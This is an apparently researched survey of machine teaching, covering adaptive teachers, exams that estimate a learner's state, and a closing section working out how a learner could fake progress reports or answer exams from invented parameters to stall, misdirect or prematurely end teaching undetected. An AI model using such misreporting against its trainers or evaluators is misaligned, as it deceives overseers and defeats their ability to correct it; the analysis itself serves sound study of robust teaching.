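Chen and colleagues find a large gain when the learner has to locate one or two separate rectangles on a grid. Cells inside the target rectangles are positive and all others are negative. The learner prefers to keep the same number of rectangles in its guess and to move as few edges as possible. It drops a rectangle only in special cases, such as when the rectangle has shrunk to one cell and the teacher shows that this cell is negative.

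Suppose the target is a single rectangle. The learner has it right but also has a surplus rectangle, a strip of 15 cells in a row. The teacher shows the middle cell of the strip, which is negative. The learner can exclude that cell by moving either the left or the right edge of the strip. Each option moves one edge, so they tie. At most seven cells remain, but they could be on either side of the middle cell.

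An adaptive teacher sees which side the learner kept and shows the middle cell of that part. Repeating this leaves at most three cells, then at most one, and the fourth example removes whatever is left. A non-adaptive teacher must show all 15 cells in the worst case, because the learner could end up keeping any cell the teacher leaves out. For a strip of 1,023 cells, the adaptive teacher would need 10 examples and the non-adaptive teacher would need 1,023.

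Chen and colleagues prove that in this task, a teacher that doesn't read the learner's state needs more examples than an adaptive teacher by a factor of at least order |h₀|/log|h₀|, where |h₀| is the number of cells in the learner's starting rectangles. With 15 cells, the adaptive teacher reads the state after each of the first three examples and saves 11 examples, so reading the state is worthwhile if three readings take fewer resources than 11 examples.

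In most other rectangle tasks, watching the learner can save at most a few examples, because few are needed anyway. Six cells are enough to teach a single rectangle to a learner that already has one: two opposite corners and the two cells just outside each of them. Twelve are enough for two rectangles. The learner's preferences are local and have ties in these tasks too, so those two conditions, though necessary for a gain, don't guarantee a large one.

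The gain is also modest in the paper's second task, where the learner guesses a point on a grid and the teacher can only rule points out. The learner moves to the nearest remaining point and prefers higher coordinates when distances are equal. An adaptive teacher needs at most 15 examples to bring it from (2, 2) to (7, 7), while a non-adaptive one needs at least 20. The adaptive teacher can let the learner go up or right, since both lead towards the target, and only has to block points that would take it too far. The non-adaptive teacher has to block more points to force the learner along one path.

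#### Simulated and human learners

Chen and colleagues tested the rectangle task on grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, averaging over 50 random pairs of starting and target hypotheses. They compared their adaptive teacher with two that choose examples without observing the learner. One shows the cell that rules out the most hypotheses, regardless of the learner's preferences. The other uses the preferences and lists all the cells it might need. The adaptive teacher needed the fewest examples in every scenario on a 15 × 15 grid. Its lead was large only when the learner's starting hypothesis had two rectangles and the target had one, and that lead grew quickly with grid size.

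The two non-adaptive teachers still read the learner's state to decide when to stop, so the simulations measure only the benefit of reading it to choose examples.

The researchers then checked whether people have local preferences. They asked 215 people to draw rectangles that fitted some colored cells, then revise the rectangles after the cells changed. When people had needed two rectangles but one would now be enough, they kept two 89% of the time. They also preferred small changes, although Chen and colleagues note that the interface may have encouraged this by letting people drag the existing edges.

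In the teaching study, 200 people each completed five lessons on an 8 × 8 grid. Each lesson ended once the teacher had revealed 60% of the cells, and anyone who hadn't reached the target by then counted as needing that many examples. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than a teacher that chose at random or one that ruled out the most hypotheses. As in the simulations, the large advantage came when learners had to go from two rectangles to one.

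This is good evidence that watching can help with real people, but it doesn't measure the adaptivity gain, because the study left out the non-adaptive teacher that takes the learner's preferences into account. Some of the advantage may come from knowing how people revise their guesses.

### Other reasons to watch

Chen and colleagues' conditions cover the worst case for a teacher that knows the learner's starting hypothesis and preferences. Reading the learner's state can be worthwhile for other reasons when the teacher knows less or cares about the average case.

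#### Random choices and limited memory

The learner that Balbach and Zeugmann study keeps its hypothesis until an example contradicts it. It then picks at random among the hypotheses that fit the examples it remembers. In one of their tasks, the target contains all n items and each wrong hypothesis leaves out exactly one, so only the missing item can make the learner change its hypothesis.

A teacher that sees the learner's hypothesis shows the missing item every time. If the learner remembers only one example, this takes n rounds on average for n items. A teacher that can't see the hypothesis does best by going through the items in a fixed order, which takes 1 + n(n − 1)/2 rounds on average. With 16 items, the averages are 16 and 121 rounds.

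Watching the learner helps less when the learner has a better memory. If the learner remembers all 16 examples, the formulas give averages of 8.5 rounds with watching and 13.6 without. In the worst case, both teachers need 16 rounds, because the learner may try every wrong hypothesis before the right one. Whether watching is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether the goal is to shorten the average lesson or the longest one.

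#### An unknown starting state

A teacher can't simulate a learner without knowing the learner's starting state. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) simulates students with different misconceptions, such as using the rule for adding fractions to multiply them. The teacher has the student answer each question before revealing the correct answer. It then works out which misconception best explains the answers so far and picks the example that should most increase the student's belief in the target concept.

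This teacher did almost as well as one that knew the misconception from the start and didn't use the answers. It did better than one that guessed the misconception at the start and kept to that guess. These students revise their beliefs by a fixed rule, so their answers only help the teacher work out their starting state.

A more accurate reading didn't lead to better teaching in Ross and Andreas's test with people, who had to work out a made-up function. Their teacher correctly identified which of two misconceptions a person had at the start in 71% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4, an older language model. The two taught about equally well, and both did better than random examples. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 may have compensated for its less accurate readings by choosing examples that people find easier, such as small numbers.

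#### Forgetting

*Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies teaching with flashcards. In its model, each word has a half-life, the time it takes for the learner's chance of recalling the word to fall by half. For the difficult words in the simulations, a correct answer multiplies the half-life by 8 and a wrong one by only about 2.8, so the teacher needs to see the answers to know how soon to repeat a word. If both kinds of answer lengthened the half-life equally, a teacher that knew the model could fix the whole schedule in advance, even though the learner would still forget.

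In user studies, learners' average gain in German vocabulary was 0.572 with the adaptive teacher and 0.462 with cards repeated in a fixed order. For recognising animal species, the gains were 0.475 and 0.390. A third method also used the learner's answers, but always showed the card the learner was least likely to recall. Its gains were 0.487 for vocabulary and 0.411 for species, closer to the fixed order than to the adaptive teacher. This suggests that much of the adaptive teacher's benefit came from planning the repetitions well, rather than just from seeing the answers.

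#### A wrong model of the learner

Watching the learner also lets a teacher adjust when the learner doesn't update as expected. Chen and colleagues tested this by making a simulated learner sometimes jump to a random hypothesis in its version space instead of following its usual preferences. Even when the learner jumped 90% of the time, the adaptive teacher needed far fewer examples than a teacher that chooses examples to rule out the most hypotheses. The researchers left out the non-adaptive teacher that relies on the learner's preferences, because its fixed sequence of examples might never bring such a learner to the target.

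A teacher that knows less about the learner depends more on feedback, which may be scarce. The 2023 paper *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* considers a learner that infers a goal from demonstrations.

The teacher doesn't know how the learner currently behaves or how it updates, and it sees only one attempt at the task per round. That attempt may not reflect the learner's usual behaviour well, so the next demonstration may be less useful.

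#### Preferences that teaching changes

In *Teaching to Learn*, a teacher helps a simulated user choose variables for a linear model. Of the 25 variables, 15 are collinear, meaning they carry much the same information, and the user should include only one of these. A naive user looks only at how strongly each variable correlates with the outcome. An enlightened user also avoids variables that overlap with those already in the model. The teacher can suggest a variable or give a tutoring session, which carries a larger penalty and has a 50% chance of making a naive user enlightened. The teacher has to infer which kind of user it has from the suggestions the user accepts.

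If only the current dataset matters, the best policy is never to tutor, because the teacher can get a good model from a naive user by never showing a second collinear variable. The paper calls this manipulation, because the user would have built a different model from the full data. The paper also proves that a teacher that never brings the learner to an enlightened state must either manipulate the learner or risk a worse model than the learner could have reached.

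The manipulated user does badly without the teacher. On ten new datasets, naive users averaged 12.34 penalty points and enlightened users 2.18, with one point for each missing independent variable or surplus collinear variable.

When future datasets count too, tutoring becomes worthwhile, and so does observing the learner's state, because the teacher can't predict which session will work. A teacher that could see the change immediately would need two sessions on average, while one without feedback would need five to be 97% sure of success.

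A teacher doesn't always need to read the learner's state to track its changing preferences. The paper's second learner is a neural network that learns good starting parameters from a series of tasks. It accepts every task and revises those parameters by a known rule, so a teacher that knows their initial values could calculate the changes.

### A checklist for the teacher

- **Does the learner's current state affect its next one?** If it doesn't, the teacher can prepare the examples in advance.
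- **Does the teacher know the starting state?** If this is all it lacks, one accurate reading at the start is enough.
- **Can the same example lead to different next states?** Ties, random choices and unpredictable forgetting all make this possible. Otherwise, the teacher can simulate the learner.
- **Would those states need different examples?** If one short sequence works for all of them, as with the corners of a rectangle, watching saves little.
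- **How reliable is the teacher's model of the updates?** If it is doubtful, occasional readings can reveal when the simulation has gone wrong.
- **Do the readings cost less than the examples they save?**

A teacher that doesn't use the learner's reports can't be misled by them, but it must also avoid using them to decide when to stop. If it prepares every example in advance but stops when the learner reports success, it can still stop too early, so it has to run the whole sequence. It can still go wrong if its model of the learner is mistaken. For the strip of 15 cells, teaching without reports takes 11 extra examples.

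## Estimating the state by examining the learner

A teacher may be unable to see the learner's parameters. It then has to estimate the learner's state from the learner's answers, and the less each answer reveals, the more questions the teacher has to ask.

### Teaching from predictions alone

The surrogate teacher in *Iterative Machine Teaching* needs only the learner's numerical answers, because in place of an example's usefulness it uses the learner's loss on that example minus the target's. With the square loss and exact labels, this difference is always half the usefulness, so the substitution does little harm.

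The approximation is worse for the hinge loss, which is zero when an answer is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall from that margin. Suppose two examples have the label +1 and the learner answers 0 on both, while the target answers 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Their usefulness is 1 and 3. But the learner's loss is 1 on both and the target's loss is 0 on both, so the surrogate teacher assigns them the same usefulness. Liu and colleagues suspect that this poor approximation explains why the surrogate teacher did poorly with support vector machines.

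They also designed an imitation teacher, for cases where teacher and learner describe the same item with different lists of numbers, or features. Seeing the learner's parameters wouldn't help much there, because they refer to features the teacher doesn't use. The imitation teacher instead trains a copy of the learner, with parameters v, in its own features. After each lesson it asks for the learner's new answer to the example it has just shown, and corrects the copy:

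new v = v − ηᵥ · (copy's answer − learner's answer) · x

ηᵥ is the copy's learning rate. The update is the one for the square loss, with the learner's answer in place of the correct label. Each answer corrects the copy only along x, and the learner changes again with the next lesson, so the copy tends to lag behind the learner.

Even so, the imitation teacher beat random examples with all three linear models in the paper, and on MNIST it was almost as fast as the omniscient teacher. Liu and colleagues also taught the final layer of a network with 6 convolutional layers, using the final layers of 9- and 12-layer networks as targets. The smaller network learned faster than with random examples, although its features weren't guaranteed to match those of the larger networks one to one.

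### The active teacher

In their black-box paper, Liu and colleagues replace gradual imitation with an exam, a set of questions that measures the learner's state without teaching it anything. Their active teacher works in a cycle:

1. It gives the learner an exam.
2. It calculates which parameters, in its own features, would produce those answers. These are the parameters of the virtual learner, the teacher's running copy of the real one.
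3. It applies the omniscient teacher's rule to the virtual learner, choosing the example that would bring it closest to the target.
4. It shows that example to the real learner, which updates. The teacher then either makes the same update to the virtual learner or holds another exam.

Suppose the target is again (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.5 and the pool is a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6), but the teacher can't see where the learner starts. It asks about (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the learner answers 1 and 0. If the unknown parameters are v₁ and v₂, then

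v₁ + v₂ = 1
v₁ + 2v₂ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives v₂ = −1, so v₁ = 2. The virtual learner is at (2, −1), a squared distance of 4 from the target. Its errors on a, b and c are 0, −2 and −1.2, so the teacher shows b. Both learners move to (2, 0), a squared distance of 1 from the target. If the teacher had skipped the exam and assumed a start at (0, 0), it would have shown c and left a squared distance of 2.92.

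The questions have to point in different directions. Asking about (2, 2) after (1, 1) would have added no information, because the answer is always twice the first.

A teacher that doesn't know the learning rate can find it with a second exam after the first lesson. In this case, the exam would show that the second parameter rose by 1. The gradient for that parameter was −2, so the learning rate must be 0.5.

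### What an exam costs

The number of questions depends on the number of parameters, d, and on what kind of answer the learner gives.

| The learner's answers | Questions per exam | What the teacher recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or probabilities | d | All the parameters |
| Numbers, with negative ones replaced by 0 | 2d | All the parameters |
| Yes-or-no labels | Order d², up to logarithms | An approximation, if it knows the parameters' overall length |

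The learner can report probabilities instead of raw outputs, because the teacher can convert them back. In logistic regression, for example, a probability of 0.73 corresponds to an output of about 1. But the conversion is sensitive to rounding when the probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to outputs of 6.9 and 9.2, so a learner that rounds its answers can distort the teacher's estimate of its state.

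When the learner returns 0 in place of negative answers, the teacher asks each question twice, once with every sign reversed. If the true answer isn't 0, exactly one reply is nonzero, and it gives the answer's size. The true answer is positive if that reply was to the original question and negative if it was to the reversed one.

Labels reveal only which side of a boundary the learner's parameters are on. With two parameters, the teacher can place each question so that the boundary splits the remaining range of directions in half. Ten questions narrow the range from 360 degrees to about 0.35. For a larger number of parameters, d, Liu and colleagues use an active learning algorithm that also halves the error in stages, but each stage takes on the order of d² questions. With labels, unlike numerical answers, greater accuracy therefore requires more questions.

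The teacher must also know the length of the parameter vector, which it can't infer from labels. Liu and colleagues assume the teacher knows this length. This is a strong assumption because the length changes as the learner learns, so a teacher that examines the learner repeatedly needs the current length each time.

#### How accurate the estimate has to be

Teaching can keep its fast rate, where the learner gets within ε of the target after on the order of log(1/ε) examples, even if the estimate has some error. Liu and colleagues' proof requires the error to stay below a fixed fraction of the distance between the virtual learner and the target, so the error has to shrink as the learner improves. When the learner is within ε of the target, the error must be at most of order ε.

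An error in the estimate can do more harm when the learner is close to the target. If the target for one parameter is 2, the learner is at 1.9 and the estimate is 2.1, the teacher will look for an example that lowers the parameter, when it should rise. If the learner were at 0, the same error of 0.2 would be harmless, because the teacher would still look for an example that raises the parameter.

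With less thorough exams, whose error after t rounds is of order 1/t², Liu and colleagues guarantee only that the number of examples needed to reach error ε is of order 1/ε². Under that bound, each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many examples, instead of a fixed number more.

### When one exam is enough

If the teacher's features and the learner's differ only by a rotation or reflection, one exam at the start is enough. Both preserve lengths and angles, so a step along x in the learner's features is also a step along x in the teacher's. The teacher can then apply each update to the virtual learner without another exam.

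This doesn't work for other differences. Suppose the learner's second feature is always twice the teacher's, so that b, which is (0, 1) to the teacher, is (0, 2) to the learner. For the same error, the learner's step in the teacher's terms is then four times as long as the virtual learner's. Because the teacher doesn't know about the stretching, it has to examine the learner again every round, although it can reuse the same questions.

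For the rotated case, Liu and colleagues also state that an error in the opening exam never grows. Their proof assumes that the real and virtual learners have the same error on each example, so they make identical updates and the gap between them stays constant. But their errors on an example x are exactly equal only if they give the same answer to it, which means there was already no gap between them along x.

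The conclusion still holds for the square loss. The gap between the real and virtual learners changes by the same formula as the learner's distance to its target, so with inputs of length 1 and a learning rate below 2, each lesson shrinks the gap or leaves it unchanged. With the hinge loss, the gap can grow. Suppose the learner has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.5 and the example is x = 1 with the label +1. If the real learner is at 0.99 and the virtual one is at 1.01, only the real one has a loss, so it moves to 1.49 while the virtual one stays at 1.01, and the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.48. A builder who relies on a single label-based exam should therefore check which loss the learner uses.

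#### Learners that forget

A forgetful learner needs repeated exams even if it shares the teacher's features, because the virtual learner doesn't undergo the same random disturbances and their states diverge.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a "lazy teacher", which sees the learner's state once and then relies on the virtual learner. If the learner doesn't forget, the lazy teacher chooses the same examples as the omniscient teacher. When the learner did forget, the lazy teacher became much slower at teaching it to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, while the active teacher still clearly outperformed random examples.

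If the disturbances stay the same size, though, regular exams can restore the fast rate only until the learner's distance from the target is about the size of one disturbance. An exam corrects the teacher's reading, but the learner forgets again after the next lesson, so it can't reliably get any closer.

Exams may not have to be frequent. In *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers*, Yang and Baba (2020) simulate groups of ten students in which nobody knows the correct answers. They assume that the students' parameters are scattered around the target, and use the exam answers to estimate both the target and each student's state. An exam every 100 rounds worked almost as well as one every round, perhaps partly because the learning rate was only 0.01, so the students changed slowly.

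The method helped weak students most, provided the group included some good students. In one test, on judging wine quality, it made the best students worse, probably because some of the estimated labels were wrong.

### How the active teacher performed

Liu and colleagues first tried the active teacher on artificial data with 50 features. When the learner answered with numbers or probabilities, it made no progress for roughly the first 50 rounds, while it took the exam, and then improved about as fast as with the omniscient teacher. When it answered only with labels, it learned slightly more slowly than with the omniscient teacher but much faster than from random examples.

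For the 7s and 9s, the teacher and the learner each represented the images with 24 random features, drawn separately. Neither set exactly determines the other, so the theorems don't cover this case. The active teacher still did about as well as the omniscient one, a little better at first and a little worse later, as its estimation errors began to matter.

The graphs for learners that answer only with labels don't count the exam questions. With 24 features, d² is 576, and the teacher held an exam every round. A random teacher could show hundreds of examples in the time an exam takes, so the results show a reduction in examples but not in total effort. The method makes sense when answering a question takes far less effort than learning from an example, which is more plausible for a program than for a person.

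The teacher could also invent exam questions freely, even though it taught from a fixed pool. If its questions must come from the pool too, numerical answers are still enough, provided the starting parameters and the target are both combinations of the pool's examples, but yes-or-no labels are not enough. For example, if a, b and c were the only possible questions, a learner at (2, −1) would answer yes, no and yes. The teacher could conclude only that the parameters point somewhere within a 53-degree wedge, and rescaling the questions wouldn't change the labels. Liu and colleagues left open whether fast teaching is possible in this case.

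### When the learner isn't a linear model

*Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* describes a teacher that sees only the learner's guesses but knows the possible hypotheses and the learner's preferences. The teacher can therefore keep a probability for each hypothesis and update the probabilities after every guess.

Suppose the learner with thresholds from 1 to 10 always moves to the nearest one that fits. The target is 7, and the teacher does not know where the learner starts. The teacher asks about 5 and the learner guesses 1, so its threshold is 5 or lower. The teacher then reveals that the correct label is 0. The learner moves to 6 from any of those thresholds, so the teacher knows its state exactly after one guess. In general some uncertainty remains, and *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* counts the teaching as successful once the probability of the target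 hypothesis reaches a chosen level, such as 0.75.

The teacher in *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) has almost none of this knowledge. It doesn't know how the learner works or which hypotheses the learner considers, though it has an upper limit on their number. It assumes only that the target is among those hypotheses and that the learner always fits every example it has seen.

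A teacher that knows this little about the learner can need far more examples if it chooses them in advance. Suppose the learner judges items by comparing one of 100 features with a threshold, but the teacher doesn't know which feature. If it did, two examples would be enough. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a pool of 200 items in which each feature has a different pair next to the boundary, so the teacher has to show all 200.

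Their interactive teacher avoids this by testing the learner's current hypothesis on the whole pool in every round. Each of the m items starts with a weight of 1/m and a random threshold. The teacher doubles the weights of the items the learner gets wrong, and repeats this until those weights add up to at least 1. When an item's weight first passes its threshold, the teacher shows that item with its correct label. Items that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore most likely to be shown. The teacher stops when the learner makes no errors on the pool.

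If t examples would be enough for a teacher that knew the learner's N hypotheses, this teacher needs on average at most

(1 + t · log₂(2m)) · ln(N/δ)

examples, where δ is the permitted chance that the teaching takes more than about t · log₂(2m) rounds. For a threshold on a pool of 1,000 items, with t = 2 and δ = 0.1, that is about 211 examples. For a million items it is about 690. Both are far more than two, but the number grows slowly with the pool.

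The exams are long because the teacher has to ask about every item in every round. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher that knows so little about the learner must ask about or show every item in the pool, since the learner's only error may be on an item the teacher skipped. The active teacher can ask as few as d questions only because it knows that the learner is linear.

Dasgupta and colleagues used the method to shrink training sets, stopping once accuracy was within 0.01 of the accuracy from the full set. On 4,000 artificial points in two moon-shaped clusters, 19 examples were enough for a support vector machine. On the 60,000 images of MNIST, 4,445 examples were needed.

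In a variant, the learner also reports when it is unsure about an item, meaning that hypotheses fitting all the examples so far disagree about it. The teacher then needs only one pass through the pool, showing just the items the learner is unsure about.

### Inferring a misconception

People and language models have no short list of parameters to solve for, but their mistakes often follow patterns. A student who says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5 has probably kept the common denominator, as one does when adding fractions. In AdapT, Ross and Andreas' set of teaching tasks, the teacher infers such misconceptions without a separate exam, because each question also teaches the student.

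This saves time, but the evidence gets weaker as the student improves. After 10 examples in the function task, GPT-4 could name a simulated student's original misconception 64% of the time. After 40 examples this fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ross and Andreas suspect that GPT-4 gave too much weight to the student's recent answers, which by then were mostly correct.

Newer work trains models for this kind of diagnosis. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) starts from a wrong answer. One model proposes a misconception, and a second model answers the question as a student with that misconception would. If the second model gives the same wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training. For instance, a student who gives the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 as 17 may think that the range is the largest number, and a simulated student with that belief also answers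 17. Training on such examples improved performance by 15% at identifying misconceptions that teachers had written down for real school questions. A match shows that the misconception could explain the answer, but other misconceptions might explain it too.

General-purpose models also seem to take the learner's knowledge into account without special training. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a learner's route through a map where each stop earns points. The learner knew only some of the connections, and the model could reveal one more. Most models' choices best fit a teacher that infers which connections the learner is missing and reveals the one with the highest expected gain. Asking the models to first list three connections the learner probably didn't know did not reliably improve their teaching, even though the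 lists were sensible.

In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) trained a language model to teach mathematics by rewarding it for its students' improvement. The students were smaller models, most with a hidden preference for one style of help, such as a step-by-step plan. They scored 36% without help, 48.6% with the untrained teacher and 69.0% with the trained one. Training also helped with three preferences it didn't include, raising scores from 47.9% to 65.1%. But the students' preferences were easy to diagnose, because a student that got the wrong kind of help replied with a scripted explanation of what was wrong.

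### Where these methods assume truthful answers

The active teacher assumes the learner's answers are true, as the surrogate and imitation teachers do. With d independent questions and d unknowns, any set of numerical answers fits some virtual learner perfectly, so the teacher cannot detect false answers unless it asks more than d questions. In the two-question exam, a learner at (2, −1) that answered 3 and 4 would have seemed to be at the target already.

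In Yang and Baba's method, false answers would distort one student's estimated state as well as the target and labels that everyone learns from, because the same answers determine all of them.

The work on hypotheses and misconceptions mostly sets up the learner to be honest. *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* defines the learner's guess as what its current hypothesis predicts. Harootonian and colleagues tell the teacher that the learner is doing its best, and the scripts in *Sherpa* always give the real reason for a refusal. Ross and Andreas paid their human participants a bonus for accurate predictions, which gave them a reason to answer as well as they could.

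The black-box teacher of Dasgupta and colleagues relies less on trust because it tests the learner's hypothesis on every item in the pool before stopping. It still assumes that the learner will keep using the hypothesis it submits. The variant that allows unsure answers offers less protection, because a learner that falsely claims to be sure about an item never gets the correct label for it.

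## What a false report does to the teaching

Papers on machine teaching study learners that forget, learners that choose at random and learners whose parameters the teacher can't see, but not learners that lie. The calculations below, which don't come from those papers, put false reports into the formulas for honest learners. In each case the learner lies only about its state and still updates by the usual rule on every example it gets.

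### Claiming to have finished

The omniscient teacher in Liu and colleagues' *Iterative Machine Teaching* checks whether the learner's parameters have converged. Suppose again that the learner starts at (0, 0) and the target is (2, 1). If the learner falsely reports that it is at (2, 1), the teacher stops, and the squared distance to the target stays at 5.

The teacher in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* stops once the learner's distance from the target falls below a set tolerance, so a false report can end the teaching without matching the target exactly. In *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching*, teaching ends when the learner's hypothesis equals the target. If the teacher finds out the hypothesis by asking, a single false answer that matches the target ends the teaching too early.

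Requiring a minimum number of lessons gives little protection. A learner at the target would get every example right, so after a report of (2, 1) the teacher calculates a difficulty and usefulness of 0 for every example and has no basis for choosing among them.

A learner can report the target without having learned it. A program can calculate (2, 1) from the correct labels of a and b while the parameters that produce its answers still have other values. If the teacher accepts a plain statement that the learner has finished, the learner doesn't even need to know the target.

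### Misdirecting a teacher whose labels are correct

A learner can also use a false report to change what the lessons cover without ending them. Suppose the pool contains a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6), and the learning rate is 0.5. The learner is at (0, 0) but reports (2, 0). A learner at (2, 0) would have errors of 0, −1 and −0.6 on a, b and c, so the teacher shows b. The real learner moves to (0, 0.5), and its squared distance to the target falls from 5 to 4.25. With an honest report, the teacher would have shown c, and the squared distance would have fallen to 1.37.

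If the learner reports (2, 0) in every round, it gets b every time. Its second parameter approaches 1, but its first stays at 0, so the squared distance never falls below 4.

A teacher might notice a report that never changes. The learner can instead report (2, 0.5) after the first lesson, (2, 0.75) after the second and so on, matching the progress of a learner that started at (2, 0). After five lessons the reported squared distance is below 0.001, so a teacher with that tolerance stops, although the actual squared distance is still 4.

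The learner can avoid lessons on its first parameter without knowing the target, by exaggerating its weakness on the second. If it reports (0, −10) in every round, its apparent errors are −2, −11 and −8.2, and the teacher again shows b. But this report never satisfies the stopping rule, so the lessons continue.

#### Why these lies can't make the learner worse

With the square loss and exact labels, each lesson changes the squared distance by −η(2 − η‖x‖²) · e², where e is the learner's actual error. A false report can change which example the teacher picks, but not that example's label or the learner's error on it. So if η‖x‖² is at most 2 for every example in the pool, a false report can stall the learning but can't increase the squared distance.

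An omniscient teacher avoids longer examples whatever the learner reports, because the formula gives a longer example a positive change for any state that gets it wrong. The teacher would consider a longer example only if the reported state got every shorter one right.

This protection depends on the labels. Suppose the pool also contains the earlier mislabeled example, the input of b with the label −3. If the learner honestly reports (0, 0), the teacher leaves the example out. But if the learner reports (2, 5), the example appears to move the learner exactly to (2, 1), so the teacher shows it, and the squared distance rises to 10.25.

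With logistic regression, a false report can do harm even if every label is correct. Suppose the learner has one parameter, now at 3, and the target is 1. The example x = 1 with the label +1 always raises the parameter, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the learner becomes more confident. With an honest report, the teacher would see that this example moves the learner away from the target. If the learner reports 0 instead, the example looks useful, and each lesson takes the learner further from the target. The drift is slow, about 0.02 in the first step at a learning rate of 0.5.

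### Steering a teacher that writes labels

A teacher that writes its own labels is easier to exploit, because it calculates each label from the learner's prediction. Let p be the learner's actual prediction on an example, p′ the prediction it reports and q the target's answer, and let s stand for η‖x‖². By the label synthesis formula, the teacher writes

y = (1 − 1/s) · p′ + q/s

After the lesson, the learner's prediction is (1 − s) · p + s · y. Substituting the label gives

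new prediction = q − (1 − s)(p′ − p)

A learner whose report is accurate lands exactly on q, while one whose report is false misses q by (1 − s) times the error in the report. If s is 1, the report makes no difference because the label is q. With a low learning rate, s is close to 0, so the learner misses q by almost the full error.

Here are four reports from a learner whose actual prediction is 0, with s = 0.1 and a target answer of 2:

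| Reported prediction | Label the teacher writes | Learner's new prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.33 | −10 | −1 |

A learner that claims its answer is already 2 gets the ordinary correct label and makes slow progress. If it claims 2.22, it makes no progress. If it claims 3.33, the teacher tries to correct an overshoot that never happened and drives the learner away from the target.

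The learner can move its prediction to any value r by reporting p + (q − r)/(1 − s). To do this it must know q and s, but if it knows s, it can work out q from an earlier report and the label it received in response.

A false report gives the learner much more power over a teacher that sets labels based on the report than over one that only selects correct examples. In the three-example pool, where s is 0.5, a learner at (0, 0) that reports a prediction of 8.8 on c gets the label −4.4, which raises its squared distance to the target from 5 to 19.52.

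The two limits that Liu and colleagues consider for such labels differ sharply in how well they protect against lies. One requires the label to stay within r of the correct one. If r is 2, the learner in the table could get only labels between 0 and 4, so a lie could keep its prediction at 0 but not lower it. For s up to 1, if a prediction starts within r of the target's answer, no lie can push it outside that range.

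Limiting labels to a range around the learner's current prediction gives no protection if the teacher takes that prediction from the learner's report. A learner that predicts 0 but reports −100 gets the label −98, the highest the teacher may give, and its prediction falls to −9.8. To protect against false reports, the limit has to be based on something the learner doesn't control.

### Answering an exam from invented parameters

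The active teacher works out the learner's parameters from its exam answers. The learner can deceive it by inventing a list of parameters and answering every question as if they were its own. The method of Liu and colleagues then recovers the invented parameters exactly.

Suppose the learner is again at (2, −1) and the exam questions are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Honest answers led the teacher to show b. If the learner instead answers as though its parameters were (0, 1), it gives 1 and 2. The virtual learner's errors on a, b and c are then −2, 0 and −1.6, so the teacher shows a. The real learner already gets a right, so its parameters don't change.

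If the teacher gives only one exam, at the start, this lie affects the whole course. The virtual learner moves to (1, 1), then to (1.5, 1), and the teacher shows example a every time. After six lessons the virtual learner's squared distance from the target is below 0.001, but the real learner is still at (2, −1).

Extra questions can expose answers that the learner made up one by one, but not answers that all come from the same invented parameters, because those agree with one another however many questions the teacher asks.

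### When lying pays

A learner has a reason to tell these lies only if it cares about the outcome. It might prefer one final state to another, or just want the lessons to end.

Game theorists have studied a closely related problem. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks his best response. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs may try to learn them by asking him or by watching his choices. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) analyse a follower who responds as if his payoffs were different.

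In their example, the leader chooses how often to play "top" rather than "bottom", and the follower plays "left" or "right". The leader earns 1 from top and left, and nothing otherwise. The follower earns 1 from bottom and left, nothing from top and left, and a fixed amount α from right. If α is 0.1, the follower will play left as long as the leader plays top no more than 90% of the time, so she plays top 90% of the time and he earns 0.1 on average. If he behaves as if right were worth 0.9 to him, he will play left only if she plays top no more than 10% of the time. She then plays top 10% of the time, which raises his average earnings to 0.9 and lowers hers from 0.9 to 0.1. The factor by which he can gain grows without limit as α approaches zero.

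Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always compute the most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time. They also consider how the leader might catch him. With real payoffs, the leader's strategies that draw the same response must form a convex region, so she could suspect a lie if they didn't. The follower can pass this test without losing any of his power to deceive. He is in the same position as the learner that answers a whole exam from one invented set of parameters.

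The follower can achieve only so much with a false report, because the leader won't settle for less than she could guarantee herself no matter how he responds. A teacher can similarly fall back on a sequence of correctly labeled examples prepared in advance.

The leader can also plan for deception. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader first commits to a policy for treating each type of follower. The follower knows the policy and can imitate another type to get that type's treatment. A teacher could likewise assume that the learner will send whichever report suits it best, and choose its rule for responding to reports accordingly.

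#### Students who game tutoring systems

Followers in these games calculate perfectly, but schoolchildren also mislead their teachers when it gets them through a lesson. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 use a program that taught them to draw scatterplots. Some were "gaming the system" by asking for hints in quick succession until the program gave away the answer, or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted one.

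The students spent only 3% of their time gaming, compared with 11% chatting about other things, but gaming was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with scores on the final test (−0.38). The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on that test, while 24 students who had started with equally low scores but never gamed averaged 68%. With so few students, this difference was only marginally significant, and the study can't rule out that the students gamed on the steps they found hardest.

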